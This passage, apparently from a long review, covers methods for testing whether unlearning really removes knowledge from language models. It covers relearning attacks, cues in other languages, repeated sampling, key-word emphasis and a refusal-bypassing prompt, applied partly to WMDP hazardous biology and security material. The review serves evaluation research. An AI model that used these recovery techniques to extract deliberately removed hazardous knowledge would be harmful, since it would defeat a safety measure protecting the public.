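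Random noise can't easily explain recovery on this scale. The formula n₂/n gives almost zero for 628 facts and 8 billion weights, and only about 15% even if *n* is just the 4,096 values that pass between the layers of such a model. A change that many of the facts share is a better explanation, and later experiments suggest what they share.

### Names, titles and sentence forms

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained a small model to forget ten of TOFU's invented authors by raising the loss on text about them. They then retrained it on questions about the same authors, leaving out every mention of one chosen book by each. One author had written *Promise by the Seine* and *Le Petit Sultan*, and the second was left out. When asked to name a book other than *Promise by the Seine*, the unlearned model answered "Tensor Law", while the retrained model answered *Le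 Petit Sultan*, a title it could not have guessed.

After brief unlearning, retraining recovered more than 70% of the missing titles. Longer unlearning made them harder to recover. More retraining did not always help, and the success rate fell beyond 40 steps. An experimenter who tests only at the end of retraining may therefore miss knowledge that returned and was then lost.

In another experiment, Hu and colleagues varied how strongly the model had linked two words. They trained a model on lists of common first names in which *Anthony Mark* appeared as a pair one to seven times, then made it forget the lists. They retrained it on passages that stopped at *Anthony* and never contained *Mark*. The table shows how often the retrained model produced the pair.

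| Length of retraining | Pair appeared once | Three times | Five times | Seven times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 steps | 0% | 1% | 2% | 8% |
| 12 steps | 0% | 1% | 17% | 48% |
| 17 steps | 0% | 23% | 97% | 100% |

The model completely recovered pairs that had appeared often in its training data, but never did so for pairs that had appeared only once. The test is therefore likely to be least sensitive to facts that were rare in the training data. These may be the facts that matter to someone who wants a private detail removed.

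The result can also depend on the kind of question used in the test. Hu and colleagues used RMU to make a model unlearn WMDP's hazardous material, then retrained it on general paragraphs about related subjects that did not directly answer the test questions. They measured the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions and had a language model rate its written answers from 1 to 10.

| Model | Multiple-choice accuracy | Written answers |
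|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.52 | 5.92 |
| After RMU | 0.31 | 1.89 |
| After retraining | 0.48 | 2.24 |
| After resetting the altered layer and retraining | 0.40 | 4.84 |

Retraining restored 83% of the lost accuracy on multiple-choice questions but only 9% of the lost quality in writing. Most written answers were still one token repeated over and over. An evaluator who looked only at the written answers would have concluded that the knowledge was gone.

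The last row suggests that the model still had the knowledge but that the corrupted layer prevented it from writing sensible text about it. Hu and colleagues zeroed the weights of the layer that RMU had altered, then retrained the model on the same paragraphs. The score for its written answers rose to 4.84, although zeroing the weights reduced its multiple-choice accuracy. General paragraphs can also teach a model things that help it write a relevant answer, so this improvement is weaker evidence of stored knowledge than the return of an unguessable title.

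Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, asked what the retraining text must have in common with the missing fact. They made a model unlearn ten TOFU authors, then tested it on questions that gave an author's place and date of birth and asked for the full name. They retrained each copy of the model on one of two sets of questions. The *topical* set covered other facts about the same authors, such as their genres and awards. The *similar-form* set asked for the full names of different authors, whom the model had never unlearned.

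To measure how alike two sentences are, they counted the single-character changes needed to turn one into the other. If this number is *D*, and the longer sentence has *M* characters, then

similarity = 1 − D / M

The similar-form questions averaged 0.45 against the test questions, and the topical ones 0.23.

The similar-form set brought back more names than the topical set with all three unlearning methods. After 50 steps of unlearning by raising the loss, training on the topical set recovered no names, while training on the similar-form set restored some within a few updates. This is surprising because only the topical questions contained the missing names. A model trained only on the retained data produced none of the missing names after training on either set, so neither set taught the answers to the test questions.

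The forgotten names came back because unlearning had mainly made the model worse at beginning the sentences that contain them. An answer like "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists mostly of stock wording that recurs across the forget set. Yoon and colleagues measured the loss on the stock wording and on the name separately, and found that the ratio of the first to the second rose steadily during unlearning. Training on other authors' names restored the stock wording, and the model could then complete the sentence with the forgotten name.

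In psychologists' terms, the names had stayed available, and retraining made them accessible again by restoring a way of answering. This is close to the simple case in which every forgotten answer is wrong by the same amount. It is also a reason to put the retraining and test questions in the same format, as Deeb and Roger did. Otherwise, retraining may leave answers in the test's format suppressed, and the test will miss facts that the model still has.

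Yoon and colleagues argue that sentence form generally matters more than subject. BLUR, an earlier benchmark that favoured subject, had given more training steps to texts on closely related subjects, and most of those texts' advantage disappeared when Yoon and colleagues equalised the steps. But Hu and colleagues found that retraining on general text about WMDP's subjects raised multiple-choice accuracy from 24.7% to 47.8% when the text was in English and to 43.8% when it was in German, even though German sentences look quite unlike the English questions. Gibberish raised accuracy by less than half a point. Perhaps form matters more when a model must write out a formulaic answer than when it only has to pick one from a list.

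The finding also suggests a remedy. Yoon and colleagues paraphrased the forget set in many ways before unlearning, so that the method could not succeed just by suppressing one stock sentence. After 50 steps of unlearning, retraining on similar-form questions no longer recovered any names, and the model also kept more of its other knowledge. However, paraphrasing reduced the similarity between the forget set and the retraining questions from 0.45 to 0.22. The names may be gone, or the retraining questions may no longer be similar enough to the forget set to undo the suppression. Retraining on equally varied questions would help distinguish these explanations.

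### Methods that resist

Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, introduce a method called JensUn, which held up much better under this kind of test. It trains the model to answer "No idea" to questions about the forget set, and to keep its original answers to other questions. Its novelty is in how it measures the distance between the model's predictions, *Q*, and the desired ones, *P*:

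JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

The Kullback–Leibler divergence (KL) and the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) both measure how far one set of probabilities is from another. At the start, the model gives "No idea" a tiny probability, *q*. The strength of the push on the network's output is 2(1 − q) when the loss uses KL alone and q(1 − q) ln((1 + q)/q) when it uses JSD. If *q* is 0.001, the push is about 2 with KL and 0.007 with JSD. KL therefore makes large changes in the first steps, which damage the model, while JSD starts with small changes and allows much longer unlearning.

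Singh and colleagues wrote 100 questions about five little-discussed historical events, including the Cod Wars and the 1883 eruption of Krakatoa. They counted a question as forgotten only if the model failed on all 15 paraphrases of it, whether or not other questions came first. By this measure, a model with 3 billion weights could answer 76% of the questions before unlearning and none afterwards. The unlearned model's general replies were about as good as the original's.

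They then retrained the unlearned model on the questions about two of the events and tested it on the 60 questions about the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. If these questions were about as easy as the rest, the original model would have answered around 46 correctly, so the longest retraining recovered only about a fifth of them.

Within a single event, the Salem witch trials, Singh and colleagues retrained the model on 2, 5 or 10 of the 20 questions. It then correctly answered 0 of the remaining 18, 1 of 15 and 1 of 10. With so few questions, a score of 1 in 10 is compatible with a true rate as high as 40%. They report tests of this kind only for JensUn, so the results don't show how much the same retraining would have recovered after a weaker method.

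JensUn trains a model to refuse, but a refusal rate would not distinguish this model from one that stops refusing after a single follow-up question.

The resistance also depends on how long the unlearning lasts. After 200 steps of unlearning, training on the retain set brought accuracy on the forgotten questions back to 23%, compared with 3% after 400 steps and 53% for GradDiff. Forgetting more people was also harder. Before any retraining, a model unlearned with JensUn could still answer 6.1% of direct questions about the famous people it was meant to forget when there were ten of them, and 16.9% when there were twenty.

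Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* why retraining restores forgotten material. They recorded a model's internal values as it read the forget set, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which these values vary. A few *dominant* directions account for most of the variation, and many *minor* ones account for the rest. Ordinary unlearning mainly changes the values along the dominant directions. Retraining often reverses more than 90% of those changes, but far less of the change along minor directions.

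Their theory, which treats the network as approximately linear, gives the share of the change that retraining reverses along a given direction:

share reversed ≈ 1 − e^(−cσ²T)

Here σ² is the variance along the direction, *T* is the number of retraining steps and *c* is a constant. Suppose a dominant direction has 100 times the variance of a minor one. When retraining has reversed 90% of the change along the dominant direction, it has reversed only 2.3% along the minor one, which would need 100 times as many steps to reach 90%. Dominant directions reflect what many facts have in common, such as subject and phrasing, so retraining on some facts also moves the model back along these directions for all the other facts. Minor directions reflect what is specific to each fact, so retraining on other facts does not consistently move the model along them.

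Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), ignores the dominant directions when it calculates the unlearning loss, so the changes fall more on the minor ones. They added it to several existing methods and repeated Deeb and Roger's test, training on four fifths of the forget set and testing on the rest. One of these methods, MLP Breaking, pushes certain internal values to be as unlike the originals as possible. Another technique, CIR, filters dominant directions out of the weight updates themselves. Each cell gives accuracy on the forgotten material before and after retraining, and guessing would give 25%.

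| Method | WMDP computer security | WMDP biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 27.0% → 51.5% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 29.0% → 49.5% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 32.7% → 39.4% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The original model scored 57.6%, 64.0% and 68.4% on the three collections. With both MCU and CIR, retraining recovered little on any of them. Most of the improvement came from CIR, and MCU alone helped little. The two techniques worked less well with RMU on computer security, where accuracy after retraining returned to 53.9% with MCU alone, 50.5% with CIR alone and 43.3% with both.

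A control experiment supports the explanation. Xiao and colleagues repeated the computer security test but ignored the same number of random directions instead of the dominant ones. Accuracy after retraining was 37.6%, no better than with CIR alone. The held-out sets are small, with about 41 questions on computer security and 29 on biology. Xiao and colleagues leave other ways of recovering knowledge, such as cleverly worded prompts, for later work.

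Their explanation makes the low scores harder to interpret. They say that MCU resists retraining because it puts its changes where training on related facts can't easily reverse them, but they don't claim that it leaves less of the original information in the weights. A model could therefore pass Deeb and Roger's test either because the facts are gone or because the method has disrupted access to them in a way that this retraining doesn't repair.

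## Testing with retrieval cues

Every test described so far retrains the model, which changes the weights being tested. An evaluator can instead use a retrieval cue, asking for the forgotten fact in a different way and checking whether the model now produces it. Tulving and Pearlstone did something similar when they gave students category names to help them remember words. The test needs no access to the weights, and because it doesn't change them, it creates no savings that could distort the next test.

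The evaluator first tries the cue on the original model, because a cue that fails there is unlikely to work after unlearning. The unlearned model and a retain-only model then both answer the plain question and the cued one. With *A* for accuracy,

cue effect = [A_unlearned(cued) − A_unlearned(plain)] − [A_retain-only(cued) − A_retain-only(plain)]

Suppose the cue raises the unlearned model's score from 4% to 31% and the retain-only model's score from 4% to 12%. The retain-only model's 8-point gain is how much the cue helps with guessing, so the cue effect is 27 − 8 = 19 points.

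The formula can mislead when unlearning has pushed a model's accuracy below the level of guessing. If the cue raises the unlearned model's accuracy from 1% to 7% while the retain-only model stays at 7%, the cue effect is 6 points, but the unlearned model still answers no better than one that never knew the facts. To count as evidence of remaining knowledge, the unlearned model's cued accuracy should also exceed the retain-only model's.

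Evaluators mostly use four kinds of cue: rewording, another language or script, related context, and repeated sampling. *Cascade* (2026) describes a protocol for testing each of 400 forgotten TOFU facts with five types of prompt: the original question, a paraphrase, an indirect question, a partial clue, and a direct request to reconstruct the answer. Three of the types have three versions each, so each fact gets eleven prompts. The retain-only model should get all eleven too, since more attempts give any model more chances to guess correctly.

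*What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) applies ACT-R, a theory of human memory, to unlearned models. In ACT-R, people remember something when activation reaches it from related ideas, so they can forget it when those links weaken, even if the memory itself remains. If unlearning works the same way, a prompt about related facts might still help a model recall the forgotten one.

### Where a cue becomes an answer

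A cue should not help a model that never learned the fact, but many useful cues do so slightly. For example, if a question asks when the World Health Organization was founded and adds that the year starts with 194, only ten answers are possible. Testing the retain-only model with the same cue measures this help, and only improvement beyond it is evidence of memory.

Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested a cue of this kind on 16 language models that had not been through unlearning. People who can't quite recall a word often can when they hear its first sound. Similarly, Sok and colleagues gave the models the first token of the correct answer and let them continue. They excluded one-token answers, since the cue would have been the whole answer. On the English questions, the first token corrected between a fifth and a half of each model's errors. A random first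 token made every model less accurate.

The first token also narrows down the answer, so these corrections don't prove that the models had stored it. As a control, Sok and colleagues compared right beginnings with wrong ones of the same type to which the model had assigned equal probability. The models continued the right beginnings more confidently, which suggests that they recognised some answers they could not start without a cue. An evaluator testing an unlearned model could also compare it with a retain-only model.

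Putting the forgotten text back into the prompt invalidates the test, because the model can copy the answer. If the prompt includes a paragraph that gives 1948 as an organization's founding year, even a competent model that has never heard of the organization can give the date, so the test measures only whether the model can read the prompt. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that unlearned models behave as if they knew the forgotten material once related knowledge is in the prompt. This matters to a developer who wants to control what a model says, but it is not evidence about what the weights retain. The same problem is harder to detect in prompts that a program has optimised to produce the answer, because they may contain the answer in a form that people don't recognise.

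### Other languages and scripts

A translated question asks for the same fact without revealing any of it. Lizzo and Heck used TOFU questions translated into Spanish, Italian, Hindi and Chinese, and also wrote the Hindi and Chinese versions in the Latin alphabet. Bilingual reviewers checked 400 items in each version and approved at least 93% of them. The unlearning method, UNLEARN, finds the part of the weights that encodes the forget set and subtracts it.

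TOFU's criterion compares how strongly the unlearned model and a model trained only on the retained data prefer right answers to wrong ones. A statistical test gives a p-value, which is roughly how often two matching models would differ this much by chance, and a value above 0.1 is a pass. The table shows the results for two models after unlearning in English. The last column gives Llama 3's general ability in each language before and after unlearning, on a scale from 0 to 1.

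| Language of the questions | Llama 3, p-value | Aya 23, p-value | Llama 3, general ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.257 | 0.315 | 0.62 → 0.60 |
| Spanish | 0.197 | 0.248 | 0.59 → 0.51 |
| Italian | 0.249 | 0.263 | 0.61 → 0.52 |
| Hindi, Latin alphabet | 0.174 | 0.149 | 0.53 → 0.41 |
| Hindi, native script | 0.0396 | 0.0398 | 0.41 → 0.28 |

Both models passed in English and failed in native-script Hindi. A single p-value of 0.04 would be weak evidence, because a perfectly matched model would score that low one time in 25, but the result was the same for both models. The failures were much clearer when the unlearning was done in Hindi. Llama 3 then passed in Hindi (p = 0.154) but failed in English (p = 0.00165) and Italian (p < 0.000001).

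Lizzo and Heck conclude that the information remained accessible in Hindi. The test doesn't quite establish this, because a low p-value shows only that the two models differ, not that the unlearned one still prefers the right answers. Llama 3 lost almost a third of its general ability in native-script Hindi, and that damage could also have made it differ from the retain-only model. It is safer to conclude that passing in English is weak evidence that a model would pass in Hindi. Of Lizzo and Heck's three levels of testing, the models passed the first, which uses the original questions, and failed the second, which changes the form of those questions.

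Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Lingual Unlearning in Multilingual Language Models*, ran this kind of test earlier with more methods, and most of them did worse than UNLEARN. Unlearning in several languages at once improved results in whichever language they left out.

A language is a useful cue only if the original model can answer in it. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, taught a model the TOFU facts only in English. Before any unlearning, it scored 93 out of 100 in English, but only 14 in Chinese, 11 in German, 15 in Russian and 10 in Turkish. A low Turkish score after unlearning in English would therefore be almost no evidence that the model had forgotten the facts.

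The same experiment shows how well a language can work as a cue when it matches the original training. After Xiang and colleagues made the model unlearn the facts in German, it scored about 7 in German but still about 76 in English. Psychologists would expect this result. In 1973, Endel Tulving and Donald Thomson proposed the principle of *encoding specificity*, which holds that a cue helps to the extent that it matches what the person stored.

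### Ten languages and a retain-only model

Shao, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cross-Lingual Transfer*, avoided the problem of untaught languages by teaching Llama 3.1 every fact in all ten languages of their benchmark. The facts concern events after the model's release, such as Hurricane Helene in 2024. The researchers then made the model unlearn the facts in one language at a time and asked it about them in all ten. They also trained a retain-only model, which provides the comparison a cue test needs.

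The table gives the share of answers that matched the right one exactly, averaged over the ten choices of unlearning language.

| Model | Forgotten facts, same language | Forgotten facts, other nine languages | Retained facts, other nine languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.96% | 69.96% | 70.13% |
| Retain-only | 7.35% | 7.35% | 70.05% |
| Raising the loss | 0.70% | 1.23% | 1.37% |
| NPO | 0.62% | 3.26% | 28.32% |
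| SimNPO | 3.14% | 6.53% | 32.38% |

All the unlearned models gave more of the forgotten answers in the other nine languages than in the one used for unlearning. Shao and colleagues conclude that forgetting carries over to other languages only partly. But even the highest score, 6.53%, is below the 7.35% of a model that never learned the facts, so on average switching language did not reveal any knowledge beyond what guessing and general knowledge would explain. This doesn't show that the knowledge was gone, because the models had also lost more than half of the facts they were supposed to keep in those languages and may have been too damaged to answer.

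The averages also hide some large leaks between languages. With one method, unlearning in Bengali left English answers with an overlap score of 0.519, where 1 means identical to the right answer. Unlearning in English left Bengali answers with a score of 0.009. The retain-only model averaged 0.208 across the ten languages. An evaluator should therefore report each pair of languages separately, with the retain-only model's score in the language tested.

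Rewording the questions had much less effect on forgotten facts. Shao and colleagues asked each question in three new ways, and scores on these facts changed by between −3.7 and +1.6 points. On facts the models were meant to keep, rewording lowered some scores by as much as 20.7 points, so the new wordings were often worse cues than the originals, even for facts the models clearly still had.

### Key words and repeated attempts

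Most tests of unlearning use *greedy decoding*, in which the model always produces the token it considers likeliest. *Leak@k* (2025) points out that this misses answers a user could get by asking repeatedly, with some randomness in the choice of tokens. If each attempt has a probability *p* of giving the right answer, the probability of getting it at least once in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

At *p* = 3%, at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds 95% of the time. A retain-only model that guesses a year correctly 1% of the time would also succeed in 63% of cases, so the 95% is weaker evidence of remaining knowledge than it looks. In the 1974 experiment, people who repeatedly tried to recall words also remembered some they had missed earlier, but they had no answer key to tell them which attempt was right.

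Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, compared repeated sampling with a prompt cue as ways to recover lost answers, using three models and six unlearning methods. They identified the words in each question that had contributed most to the original model's right answer, and found that unlearned models often gave those words less weight. The cue emphasised these words in the prompt, and the model then answered with greedy decoding. The table shows the average share of lost answers that each approach recovered.

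| Forgotten material | Repeated sampling | Emphasised key words |
|---|---|---|
| News articles | 33.8% | 51.2% |
| Harry Potter books | 15.3% | 30.7% |
| WMDP biology | 31.3% | 54.4% |

Emphasis recovered 1.5 to 2 times as much as sampling. The added words came from the question, so they could not contain the answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that unlearning often leaves the knowledge in place but weakens its connection to the question. This is close to what psychologists mean by information that is available but not accessible.

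However, the main results have no retain-only model for comparison, and the method tries several combinations of key words for each question. If one correct answer counted as recovery, some of the recovery could be luck. On a question with four options, a model that guessed independently on three prompts would be right at least once 58% of the time, so the 54.4% on WMDP is weak evidence. Luck is less likely to explain the news and Harry Potter results, because those questions are not multiple choice. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026), a later benchmark, includes both key-word emphasis and repeated sampling among its tests.

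### When cues fail and relearning works

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2026), Xu, Yue and colleagues describe a case in which every cue failed. They made Yi-6B, a model with 6 billion weights, unlearn scientific abstracts and computer code through 100 successive removal requests, each time by raising the loss. Accuracy on the forget set fell from 78.90% to zero. They then tried to bring it back:

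| Attempt | Accuracy on the forget set |
|---|---|
| Five examples from the forget set in the prompt | 0.01% |
| Reworded prompts | 0.03% |
| A prompt meant to bypass refusals | 0.03% |
| Relearning the forget set | 78.21% |

This resembles the human experiments in which people could neither recall nor recognise a number–noun pair but still relearned it faster than a new one. An evaluator who relied on cues would have concluded that the material was gone, but relearning brought back almost all of it.

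But the model relearned from the forget set itself, so the 78.21% includes whatever it learned from that set the second time. The students in Groninger and Groninger's study also saw the answers again, but they then did better on intact pairs than on shuffled ones, which was the evidence of memory. Xu and colleagues have no equivalent of the shuffled pairs.

Training on the same amount of unrelated text raised accuracy to 65.66%. This seems to rule out re-teaching, since the text did not contain the forgotten material, but it may not show that the model still remembered particular documents. The unlearning had probably damaged the model's general abilities. At a slightly lower learning rate, accuracy on the retain set also collapsed, from 65.5% to 6.2%, and the model did no better than guessing on a test of common sense. Accuracy on abstracts and code presumably measures how often the model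 predicts the next token, and a working model can predict many tokens in a text it has never seen. The unrelated text may therefore have restored only the model's general command of language.

Training on a tenth of the forget set is more suggestive. It restored accuracy to 67.28%, even though training left out the other nine tenths. The same amount of retained text restored only 0.05%, so the forgotten text clearly had an effect that retained text did not. But unlearning had targeted this kind of text most strongly, so training on a little of it might be the quickest way to undo the damage, even in a model that remembered none of it.

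To separate these explanations, Xu and colleagues would need a version of Yi-6B that had never trained on the abstracts and code. They would put it through the same unlearning, so that it was similarly damaged, and then the same relearning. If it reached 78% just as fast, the original model's recovery would reflect repair and re-teaching. If it learned more slowly or stopped lower, the difference would be savings. Training such a model would be expensive, so they could instead expand the forget set with papers and code published after Yi-6B was trained, and check whether the model recovers the old documents better than the new ones.

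### Cues that make recall worse

A cue can also make a memory harder to recall. In 1968, the psychologist Norman Slamecka had people learn lists of words, then gave some of them part of the list as a cue. They recalled fewer of the remaining words than people who got no cue. Psychologists call this *part-set cueing inhibition*. One explanation is that the cue words keep coming to mind and block the others, and another is that they disrupt the order in which a person would have gone through the list. People often recall the missing words once the experimenter takes the cues away, so in those cases they had not lost them.

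The category names that helped Tulving and Pearlstone's students pointed to a group of words without naming any of them. When members of the group are used as cues, they compete with the words still missing. The five examples in the Yi-6B experiment were cues of this kind, since they came from the forget set. Nobody can tell whether they interfered, because accuracy was already zero and could not fall further.

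Cues that mention other forgotten facts may also make unlearned models perform worse. After RMU, more text on the forgotten subject could further scramble the model's activations, and a model trained to refuse questions on the subject could become more likely to refuse. An evaluator can test for this by comparing these cues with ones that give only a general topic.

Even without interference or unlearning, a model may fail to produce a fact because the request has the wrong form. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) compares two models that learned the same facts from plain statements. One had earlier practised answering in five forms, such as lists. Both recalled the facts almost perfectly when the prompt resembled the training statements. When the prompt was a list, the model with earlier practice still answered accurately, but the other failed, even after more training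 on the statements. An evaluator who used only lists would have concluded that the failing model had never learned the facts.

A failed cue is therefore weak evidence of loss until the evaluator has shown that the cue can recover hidden knowledge. The cue must at least work on the original model, but that isn't enough, because the knowledge there isn't hidden. A better test uses a model that certainly contains the facts but no longer gives them, like the one Deeb and Roger built by freezing half the layers and applying unlearning to the rest. If the cue recovers most of the facts from that model and none from the model being evaluated, its failure starts to count as evidence of removal.

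## Testing with competing answers and unrelated training

A memory that no cue brings back may still interfere with conflicting new learning. In 1893, the psychologist John Bergström timed people sorting 80 cards into piles by the word or picture on each card. They then sorted the reshuffled cards with the piles in different places. As MacLeod recounts in *Interference theory*, the second sort took considerably longer, and people often put cards where the old piles had been. When the second deck had different words or pictures, people were hardly any slower, so fatigue was not the cause. The delay and the misplaced cards showed, without a recall test, that people still remembered the old arrangement.

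An experimenter could look for the same two signs in an unlearned model by teaching it a new answer to a question it has supposedly forgotten.

### Two answers to one question

Psychologists call this design *A-B, A-C*. People first learn to answer each cue A with a word B, then with a different word C. In the best-known example, from 1959, Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood paired nonsense syllables with adjectives. Sougné and French (2001), in *Synfire Chains and Catastrophic Interference*, give the example of *dax*, which is paired with *regal* on the first list and *dirty* on the second.

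*Short-Term Reductions in Retroactive Inhibition as a Function of Unreinforced Recall* (Delprato, 1968) describes an experiment in which people learned eight pairs, each a syllable and an adjective, until they got the whole list right once. They then practised a second list, which paired the same syllables with new adjectives, for 1, 5, 10 or 20 trials, depending on their group. Finally, they saw all eight syllables and had four minutes to write down both adjectives for each. Because they could give both answers, remembering the second adjective strongly did not have to keep them from writing the first. Recall of the first list declined gradually with more practice on the second. People still recalled more than half of the first list when they had stopped improving on the second.

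Barnes and Underwood's result convinced many psychologists that learning C weakens the memory of B. Delprato's experiment suggests that some of the missing words were still available. Before a final test of the same kind, some people spent about seven minutes trying to recall the first list without feedback. They did better on it than people who had spent the time on something else. The extra attempts did not help people who had never learned a second list.

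Neural networks forget the first list much faster. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) describes an experiment by McCloskey and Cohen in which a network's accuracy on the first 17 sums fell from 100% to 20% within five trials of training on the next set, to 1% after five more, and to zero by the fifteenth. When they trained a network on an A-B, A-C list, it lost almost all of the first answers before it got any of the second ones right.

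New learning can also eliminate savings. French describes rats that learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then after 8 seconds, and then after 40 seconds again. The second switch was no faster than the first. Rats that had learned both intervals together could switch back quickly. Teaching a network competing answers may therefore destroy the memory the test is meant to detect, so experimenters should always work on a copy of the network.

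### The test for an unlearned model

Suppose an unlearned model no longer says that the World Health Organization dates from 1948. The experimenter trains it to answer 1949 instead, does the same with many other forgotten facts, and gives a retain-only model identical training. If the old answers survive, the unlearned model should learn the new ones more slowly than the retain-only model, or give the old ones as errors during training, which the retain-only model should not do.

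Unlike ordinary relearning, this training never supplies the true answer, so if the unlearned model outputs 1948 more often than the retain-only model does, re-teaching cannot be the reason.

The earlier model of savings can also predict the delay. In that model, each training step adds *v* to the strength of the answer it teaches. The retain-only model needs *c/v* steps to learn the answer, and a leftover strength *m* saves the unlearned model *m/v* of them. Suppose each possible answer has its own strength, the network produces the strongest answer, and an answer counts as learned once it leads by *c*. To learn the false answer, the unlearned model must first overcome the old answer's lead, so it needs *(c + m)/v* steps, which is *m/v* more than the retain-only model needs. If the retain-only model needs 40 steps and the unlearned model relearns the truth in 24, the unlearned model should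 need 56 to learn the false answer. The delay would probably be shorter in practice, because real training also lowers the strengths of the answers it does not teach.

The model assumes that the old answer still scores higher than competing answers. This may not be true after unlearning, because methods such as NPO lower the old answer's score. In that case the old answer can interfere only if the new training reverses the suppression. This could well happen, since Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that training on other questions of the same form brought back forgotten names. The old answer's probability would then rise over the first few steps and fall as the network learned the false answer. If the suppression holds, the network may learn the false answer without delay, even though the old one is still in its weights.

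### Measurements and controls

Unlearning can also make a model slower to learn anything on the subject, which would look like interference. To allow for this, the experimenter also teaches both models answers to new questions of the same kind, ones that never had an earlier answer. With *T* for the number of steps needed to reach a fixed accuracy,

delay = [T_unlearned(old questions) − T_unlearned(new questions)] − [T_retain-only(old questions) − T_retain-only(new questions)]

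For example, the unlearned model might need 56 steps to learn the old questions and 44 to learn the new ones, while the retain-only model needs 41 and 40. The delay due to interference is then (56 − 44) − (41 − 40) = 11 steps. Without the new questions, the experimenter would have estimated it as 56 − 41 = 15 steps.

The second measurement is how often each model's wrong answers match the old answer, which the experimenter should count from the first step. Delprato describes experiments from 1940 in which people learned a second list for up to 40 trials and then tried to recall the first. As practice on the second list increased, the number of its words they gave by mistake rose and then fell sharply, but their recall of the first list hardly improved. A low count late in training is therefore weak evidence that nothing is interfering.

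The model should write its answers rather than choose them from a list. In experiments from 1914 that MacLeod describes, learning new material made it harder for people to recall what they had learned before, but never harder to recognise it.

Each false answer should be about as common and plausible as the true one, or the models may differ for reasons unrelated to memory. It should also clearly conflict with the true answer. If the two are close in meaning, as the old and new adjectives were in Barnes and Underwood's second experiment, the old memory can help the learner instead of interfering.

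Finally, the experimenter should give the same training to the original model, before any unlearning. That model holds the old answers, so it should show a delay and give some old answers as errors. If it overwrites them within two or three steps, as McCloskey and Cohen's network nearly did, the experimenter needs to lower the learning rate and measure its answers after every step. If there is still no delay, the test cannot detect even an intact memory.

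There is almost no direct evidence on how well these tests work with unlearned models. In the closest experiment, Zhou's, training models on wrong answers first did not measurably slow their later learning of the right ones. Those models had not been through unlearning, but the result is a reason to expect small effects.

Deeb and Roger found more encouraging evidence that an old answer can survive a new one. One of their unlearning methods trained the model on wrong answers, which amounts to an A-C list, yet most of the true answers from the main training survived. Nobody measured whether the true answers slowed the learning of the wrong ones. Until someone does, slower learning or a surplus of old answers would be evidence of surviving knowledge, but finding neither would be little evidence that the knowledge was gone.

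### Competing statements in a prompt

Language models also confuse old and new answers when both appear in the prompt. In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) gave models a text that set a variable to one value after another, then asked for the current value. Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, made 333 errors, 331 of which were earlier values of the same variable. It was almost always right when the text was just as long but the value never changed. Much stronger models have the same difficulty with harder material. Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of 40 questions correctly after reading logs of 2,048 operations, but got all 40 right when it saw only the final state.

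These errors look like those of a person who gives B when asked for C, but the cause is different. The old value is in the text, and the model picks it instead of the current one. Guo and colleagues trained a simple classifier, or *probe*, to identify the current value from the model's internal state. When Qwen gave an old value, the probe still assigned the current one an average probability of 84.8%. With randomly reassigned labels as a control, probes on Qwen and a Llama model scored only 3.2% to 6.4%.

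The error seems to come from *attention*, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. If the model divides its attention equally between the current value and *k* old ones, the current value gets 1/(*k* + 1) of the total, or 20% with four old values. Guo and colleagues corrected most of the errors by redirecting attention towards the current value, without changing any of the model's weights.

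A model can make this kind of error about a variable that never appeared in its training, so the error isn't evidence of what its weights store. In a competing-answer test, the experimenter should therefore teach the new answers by training, then ask each question in a fresh prompt without ever showing the old answer. If the model still gives the old answer more often than a retain-only model does, that answer can only have come from the weights.

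The format of the questions also matters, because a list of options can hide the errors the experimenter wants to count. On one set of questions about changing preferences, Qwen was about equally accurate whether it wrote its answers or chose them from a list. But 82.1% of its written errors were old preferences, compared with 29.4% of its multiple-choice errors.

### Recovery after training on something else

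People sometimes recover an old answer without studying it again, which psychologists call *spontaneous recovery*. Delprato cites a 1948 experiment in which people had learned two answers to each cue and could give whichever came to mind. Over the next 24 hours, the gap in recall between the two lists narrowed, perhaps because the first answers were coming back. A network's weights do not change while it is not being trained, so the closest counterpart is recovery during training on other material.

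In *From Dormant to Deleted*, Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on the 50,000 pictures of CIFAR-10 and used several methods to make it forget 500 pictures of aeroplanes. They picked unusual pictures, which a network tends to get wrong unless it has trained on them. After unlearning with methods such as SCRUB, accuracy on these pictures was around 50%, close to that of a network retrained from scratch without them. They then trained both networks for ten more epochs on the retain set alone. The unlearned network's accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network's stayed at about 50%.

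The extra training included none of the forgotten pictures, and it did not help the network that had never seen them. The unlearned network must therefore have kept information about them, even though it had passed a common privacy check. The check uses a network's loss on a picture to judge whether the picture was in its training data. It was right 51.6% of the time for SCRUB and 52.2% for the retrained network, compared with 50% for guessing.

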